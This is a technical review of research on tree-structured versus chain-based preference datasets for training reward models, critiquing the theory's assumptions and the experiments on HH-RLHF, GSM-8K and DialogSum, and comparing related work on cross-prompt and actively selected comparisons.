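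Some of the looseness instead makes trees look worse. A typical cluster has log B starting points, and a path can use the nearest one, which is usually much closer than a random member of the cluster. If the responses lie along a line, for example, the average distance to the nearest of B random points is proportional to 1/B, with no logarithm. The chain's lead in case B comes entirely from that logarithm, so it may not be real either.

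The best-path rule matters here too. Suppose 20,000 comparisons join 2,000 clusters, about 20 per cluster. The best path between two clusters has about three jumps. The resistance used by Hendrickx and colleagues combines all paths, which in a well-connected graph cuts the label noise between two clusters to about a tenth of that of one jump. If trips through different clusters also have independent errors, the middle of a chain-based path then adds very little error. Only the ends add much, and the ends of tree-based paths do too. Much of the tree's predicted advantage may therefore come from ignoring all but one path.

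### The missing label noise

The case A bound for trees also depends on dropping a term between equations 93 and 94 in the appendix. Equation 93 includes the label noise from every jump, which totals about log n / log log n units. Equation 94 keeps only the contribution from the end trips. This is safe if that contribution is larger than the total label noise on the path.

The definition of case A doesn't guarantee this, because it only requires one trip inside a cluster to be at least as uncertain as one label. That is enough for chains, whose paths have about as many long trips as labels, but tree-based paths have only two long trips, however many labels they include.

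In the four-jump example, suppose each long trip adds 3.3 to the total uncertainty, the same as a label, and short trips add almost nothing. The totals are then about 30 for the chain and 20 for the tree. Adding more jumps can't raise the ratio above 2, whereas the theorem's ratio grows without limit. The tree has its full advantage only if uncertainty inside clusters is far greater than label noise and stays so as paths get longer.

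Collecting more data on the same task eventually moves a project from case A, where trees have the lower bound, to case B, where chains do. More comparisons allow smaller clusters, which have less uncertainty inside them. If I = 330 and α = 0.5, a trip inside a cluster is as uncertain as a single label once there are 10,000 clusters, which takes about 117,000 comparisons. The tree's formula fails earlier, at about 57,000 comparisons, when the label noise it omits overtakes the term it keeps.

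Qiu and colleagues avoid this in the mathematics by letting I grow with the dataset (Assumption B.16). The claim that trees do better "asymptotically" in case A is therefore about a series of increasingly hard tasks, each with a larger dataset than the last, and not about what happens as a developer buys more labels for the same task.

### Are the leaves of a subtree really close?

The tree's advantage also depends on γ. Qiu and colleagues note that its value doesn't affect their derivations, which is true of the asymptotic result as long as γ is positive. If γ were zero, crossing a subtree would add F(B), about the same as crossing a cluster in a chain-based dataset, and the two case A bounds would be identical. So the proof assumes that shared openings make rewards unusually similar and works out what follows, rather than deriving their benefit from anything more basic.

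The size of γ matters for realistic datasets. With n = 20,000, α = 0.1 and γ = 1, crossing a subtree still adds 47% of F(B) to a path's total. A path crosses about five subtrees, and these crossings together add about as much as the two long trips, although the final formula omits them. The predicted advantage is largest when α is small, which is also when a tight subtree helps least.

How similar the rewards are must depend on the task. Two summaries that share their first two sentences will often be about equally good. This is less likely for two solutions to a mathematics problem that begin the same way. In one of the problems that Qiu and colleagues print, Nellie has 380 toy bricks, loses 57 and gives 24 to her sister. Two solutions could both begin with 380 − 57 = 323, then one correctly subtracts 24 and the other adds it. They share half their text, but a labeller would strongly prefer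 the correct one.

The proof also uses much larger trees than the experiments, whose trees had at most eight leaves. For 20,000 comparisons, the best choice of B is about 970, which gives about 940,000 leaves for a single prompt.

### From the average to every response

Corollary 4.6 connects these results to the macro-level theory. It states that the conclusion of Theorem 3.1, uniform convergence of the rewards and the policy, holds for both kinds of dataset.

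But Theorem 3.1 requires the variance to go to zero for the worst pair of responses, and Theorem 4.5 bounds only the average over pairs. The average can be low even when the rewards of a few responses are still very uncertain. If the reward model overrates those responses, a policy trained to get high scores might learn to produce them.

If the set of responses were fixed and finite, an average variance that went to zero as labels accumulated would force every pair's variance to zero, because no pair's variance can exceed the average multiplied by the number of pairs. This argument doesn't apply here, because Assumption B.16 requires the responses to vastly outnumber the comparisons however large the dataset becomes. The corollary also cannot hold in Case A, the only setting in which trees have the lower bound, because uncertainty inside clusters never goes to zero there.

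### What survives

Tree-structured comparisons could help when labels are scarce, responses to a prompt vary widely, and the pretrained model represents responses with the same opening as similar in quality. Concentrating comparisons on a limited number of tight groups could then let a reward model connect distant responses with less accumulated error. This hypothesis is coherent, but the theory doesn't prove that the benefit exists or reliably estimate its size.

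One could test it without mapping an induced Bayesian network, by collecting a chain-based and a tree-based dataset of the same size on the same prompts and comparing their connectivity, using Pukdee and colleagues' definition. A more direct test is to train reward models on both datasets and compare the resulting language models, as Qiu's group did.

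## Did tree-structured data produce better models in experiments?

Qiu and colleagues trained reward models on tree-based and chain-based datasets of the same size, then used each reward model to tune a language model. The language models tuned with the tree-based reward models did better on all three tasks. But the datasets differed in more than their shape, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from shared openings.

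### Building the trees

Each tree starts from a prompt. The SFT model first writes a reference answer, always choosing the most likely next token. The algorithm divides the number of clauses in this answer by three, the maximum depth of the tree, to set a minimum length for each segment. The model then writes the real answers. Whenever a segment is long enough and the model has just written a full stop, question mark or similar separator, the algorithm splits the answer into two continuations. Three levels of two-way splits give at most eight answers per prompt.

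In one of the printed pairs, both answers to a request for help with a strawberry smoothie open with the same list of ingredients. One then describes the blending in three sentences and the other in two.

The algorithm also controls the sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's choices are. The temperature is 1.4 for the first segment and falls by 0.2 at each level, so that answers start varied and end coherently. If a segment overlaps with its sibling, the algorithm raises the temperature to make the two differ more, but never above the preceding segment's temperature. The temperature for the chain-based dataset is 1.2 throughout.

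Qiu and colleagues formed each pair from any two leaves of a tree. A full tree of eight answers contains 28 possible pairs. Four of these share two segments, eight share only the first, and the other 16 share only the prompt. So if the pairs were chosen at random, more than half had no common opening. The reported answer lengths are consistent with this, since shared openings made up only 13% to 14% of the text of tree-based answers on each task.

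### Models, labels and judges

The three tasks were responding to conversation prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, solving elementary math word problems from GSM-8K (which contains 8,500), and summarizing dialogues from DialogSum. The starting model was Alpaca-7B for conversation and a fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B for the other two. Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones.

Each dataset had about 20,000 pairs of answers, and GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair in place of human labellers. When two answers shared an opening, GPT-4 received that opening as part of the context and compared only what followed. Its instructions were to watch for verbosity and avoid declaring ties. In the smoothie example, GPT-4 preferred one answer because it was more succinct.

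GPT-4 also judged the final models' answers to new prompts. The judging criteria were worded differently from the labelling criteria, and GPT-4 had access to the correct solutions for GSM-8K.

### Results with PPO

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred one model's answers to another's.

| Task | Chain over SFT | Tree over SFT | Tree over chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 72% | 78% | 74% |
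| GSM-8K | 57% | 65% | 63% |
| DialogSum | 58% | 66% | 58% |
| Average | 62% | 70% | 65% |

The headline figure of 65% comes from the last column. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two columns imply that the tree-based version should beat the chain-based one only about 58% of the time on every task. The DialogSum result matches this, but the HH-RLHF result is much higher. A small, consistent difference in style could explain the excess. If two models give similar answers but one is always slightly more concise, a judge told to watch for verbosity might usually choose that one, even though both models beat the SFT model about equally often.

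The accuracy results on GSM-8K are more convincing because they don't depend on the judge's preferences. The SFT model solved 36% of the test problems, DPO 41%, PPO with the chain-based reward model 43%, and PPO with the tree-based one 51%. On the standard test set of 1,319 problems, the eight-point gap between the two PPO models is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of questions. Better training answers don't explain the gap either, since the chain-based dataset contained slightly more correct ones.

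These figures are also a reason to be careful with GPT-4's verdicts. The DPO model's solve rate was five percentage points higher than the SFT model's, yet GPT-4 preferred the SFT model's answers 53% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the tree-based reward model is better at judging the steps of a solution. In one of their examples, Mary has 400 sheep, gives away a quarter, and then gives away half of the rest. Early in training, the model trained with the tree-based reward model reached the correct answer of 150 through meaningless algebra. Two epochs later, its steps were correct too. But they show no matching examples from the model trained with the chain-based reward model, and it may have improved in the same way.

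### Best-of-N fine-tuning

In a second set of experiments, the researchers used Alpaca-7B to generate N answers to each training prompt, selected the answer the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on the selected answers. Raising N makes the reward model's task harder because it has to rank more answers correctly near the top, and the larger set is more likely to include an answer with a mistakenly high score.

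The results kept improving as N rose from 4 to 512 with the tree-based reward model, but barely changed with the chain-based one. This fits the claim that trees help a reward model make fine distinctions, although GPT-4 was again the judge.

The researchers also tried including unfinished answers, which end at an internal node of the tree. In one version, half of the pairs contained at least one unfinished answer, and in another, two thirds did. Both versions did worse than a dataset of complete answers, so comparing the openings themselves didn't help, though shared openings may still be useful.

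Another experiment increased the tree-based dataset from 21,000 pairs to 42,000 and then 85,000, and results improved each time. There was no chain-based dataset at the larger sizes, though the comparison would have been useful because the theory predicts an advantage for trees only while labels are scarce.

### How much reading do trees save?

Qiu and colleagues also claim that trees make labelling cheaper. The text to compare was 21% shorter on average when shared openings were left out. The reduction was about a quarter on HH-RLHF and GSM-8K but only 0.5% on DialogSum.

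About two fifths of the average saving comes from the tree-based answers being shorter overall, not from sharing. A human labeller would also need to read the shared opening once to understand what follows. Counting it once per pair reduces the average saving to 15% and makes the tree-based pairs on DialogSum 8% longer than the chain-based ones.

### What else differed between the datasets?

Temperature is the most obvious alternative explanation. The tree's base temperatures of 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0 average to the chain's 1.2, but they concentrate variety at the start of an answer, where it can change the whole approach. The tree algorithm also pushed sibling branches to differ, and the chain-based procedure had no equivalent step. Either difference could have produced more informative pairs even without shared text.

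Answer length is another possible explanation. Complete tree-based answers were 15% shorter than chain-based ones on HH-RLHF and 13% shorter on GSM-8K, but 16% longer on DialogSum. The tree-based models' win rate over the chain-based ones was also highest on HH-RLHF (74%), followed by GSM-8K (63%) and DialogSum (58%). Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but the judge was told to penalize verbosity, so length is hard to dismiss. Qiu and colleagues don't report the lengths of the final models' answers, which would help to settle this.

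The experiments also used GPT-4 as both labeller and judge, so a reward model that learned GPT-4's quirks would score well whether or not people liked the results. The GSM-8K accuracy figures resolve this concern for mathematics, but not for conversation or summarization. They also can't be used to separate the effect of shared openings from that of the temperature schedule.

Qiu and colleagues report no repeated training runs. PPO results can vary with the random seed, so with a single run per condition, readers can't tell how large a gap would arise by chance.

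A fairer comparison would build several trees for each prompt with the same temperatures, then form one dataset from pairs within a tree and another from pairs that span two trees. The same process would generate the answers in both datasets, but only the first would contain pairs whose answers share an opening.

### Is this a test of the theory?

The theory predicts lower uncertainty about reward differences, but the experiments didn't measure that uncertainty. It could have been measured by training several reward models on fresh labels for the same pairs and seeing how much their estimated reward differences vary, or by using the connectivity measure that Pukdee and colleagues proposed.

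The trees were also far smaller than the single tree in the proof. A tree of eight answers has only 28 distinct pairs, so 20,000 distinct pairs require at least 700 prompts. Trees this small can't contain the long inference paths that the predicted saving depends on. Most of what these reward models learned must have carried over between prompts, a transfer the theory leaves out.

The experiments are therefore better seen as a test of a data-collection method than of the theory. For models of that generation, the method worked well on GSM-8K and plausibly on the other tasks.

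### Comparing answers to different prompts

Other researchers have improved reward models by changing which answers labellers compare. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, asked whether both answers need to come from the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't require this, as long as the reward model can score any combination of prompt and answer.

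Sun and colleagues argue that comparing answers to different prompts can make labels more accurate. Labellers make fewer mistakes when two answers differ more in reward, and answers to different prompts tend to differ more because some prompts attract better answers than others. In one example, rewards for a given prompt follow a bell curve, and labellers comparing two answers to the same prompt choose correctly 67.5% of the time. If the average reward varied across prompts as much as individual answers vary within one, comparing across prompts would raise this to about 72.5%. They proved that such comparisons never lower expected label accuracy, provided that rewards for each prompt follow the same symmetric, single-peaked shape and that larger differences bring diminishing gains in accuracy.

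They then tested the idea with six base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on the helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic's data. An existing reward model, with added noise, supplied 40,000 labels per dataset. To test each new reward model, they had it choose the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, then checked the choice against the existing model's scores. Training on cross-prompt comparisons gave better results.

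To find out why, they scored ten answers to each prompt and built two artificial datasets. One paired the two middle-ranked answers, which were nearly equal in quality, and the other paired the best with the worst. With near-equal answers, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a lot. With best-worst pairs, cross-prompt comparisons helped much less. Random pairs differed in reward by about as much, on average, as the near-equal pairs, so typical projects may have the same problem.

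These experiments are stronger than those of Qiu and colleagues in some ways, with more models and five random seeds. But a reward model can score any two answers on the same scale, which people may not be able to do. Someone might easily choose between two smoothie recipes but have no idea whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre summary.

### Do shared openings make pairs less useful?

Shared openings make two answers more alike, which seems to conflict with this result. *Long Live The Balance* (2026) provides some evidence for this concern. It attributes a weakness of random branching to shared openings, which reduce the diversity of the solutions, though it uses trees to sample solutions for reinforcement learning rather than to train reward models.

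Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use a formula that helps to explain when similarity is a problem. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, the information that one comparison gives about the weights is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (difference in features)²,

where p is the probability that the first answer wins. (With many features, the square becomes a matrix.) The first factor is largest for a near-tie, while the second is larger when the answers differ more. Suppose there is one feature, with a weight of one. A pair that differs by half a point gives 0.06 units of information. The maximum is 0.44, for a difference of about 2.4 points, where the better answer wins 92% of the time. At five points it is back down to 0.17, because the result is nearly certain in advance.

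So a shared opening makes a comparison less informative if the two answers barely differ in anything relevant to quality. But answers can share an opening and still differ in quality, as in the toy-brick problem, where solutions with the same first step could be right or wrong. This may be part of the reason that trees did well on GSM-8K.

The theory doesn't require labellers to compare similar answers either, because nearly all of its comparisons join different subtrees. Sun and colleagues' results address a separate question, which pairs produce reliable labels. Together, the theory and these results suggest that a project using trees should favour pairs from different branches. A project could also combine the two ideas by comparing leaves from trees that answer different prompts, which would add the links between prompts that the induced Bayesian network lacks.

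### Choosing the most informative pairs

A project can choose what to label next based on what the reward model has already learned, instead of fixing the dataset's shape in advance. Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for doing this. Their preferred rule, D-optimal design, selects the batch of pairs that maximizes the determinant of the total information matrix. This favours batches that cover many directions in feature space over batches that repeatedly measure the same one.

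In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, giving 22,500 possible same-prompt pairs. Each selection rule picked between 125 and 1,000 pairs from a random 20,000 of these. A reward model labeled the chosen pairs, and they retrained their model. Over three base models, two datasets and five seeds, D-optimal design and a variant that accounts for earlier labels were the most accurate and stable. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining helped further. Allowing pairs of answers to different prompts improved all eight rules.

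In a two-dimensional illustration, D-optimal design often compared many points with a single anchor. This pattern resembles the star graph, which Shah and colleagues found to be among the best designs for a fixed set of items.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that such rules spend labels on the wrong pairs. Suppose the data show that A is better than B by somewhere between 1 and 5 points, while the difference between C and D lies between −0.3 and 0.5. A rule that reduces the widest uncertainty would ask about A and B, even though we already know which is better. Zhao and Jun would ask about C and D. Their methods needed fewer labels than earlier ones on real and synthetic data. (The rule that Shen and colleagues use already accounts for part of this, because p(1 − p) is small for lopsided pairs.)

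The better approach depends on how the reward model is used. Picking the best of N answers only requires ranking them correctly. Theorem 3.1 also requires correct reward differences, because the policy's probabilities depend on them.

None of these studies included tree-based datasets, so we can't say whether trees would beat selection rules. A project could also use both, with the tree determining which answers exist and the selection rule then determining which of them to compare.

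### Branching chat histories

Qiu and colleagues end by proposing a way to get trees without generating them specially. Many chat interfaces let users edit an earlier message, which starts a new branch of the conversation while keeping the old one. A developer could ask for comparisons between any two nodes of the resulting tree.

Collecting branches from users' conversations would provide real dialogue with long shared histories, but the data would differ from the trees in the experiments. When a user edits a message, the replies on the two branches answer different questions, so a preference for the second reply might only mean that the user asked a better question. The branches are also not random samples, because people tend to edit a message when the first reply has disappointed them. Asking for a second reply to the same message keeps the question the same, but the branches are still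 not random samples. Qiu and colleagues have not tested the proposal.
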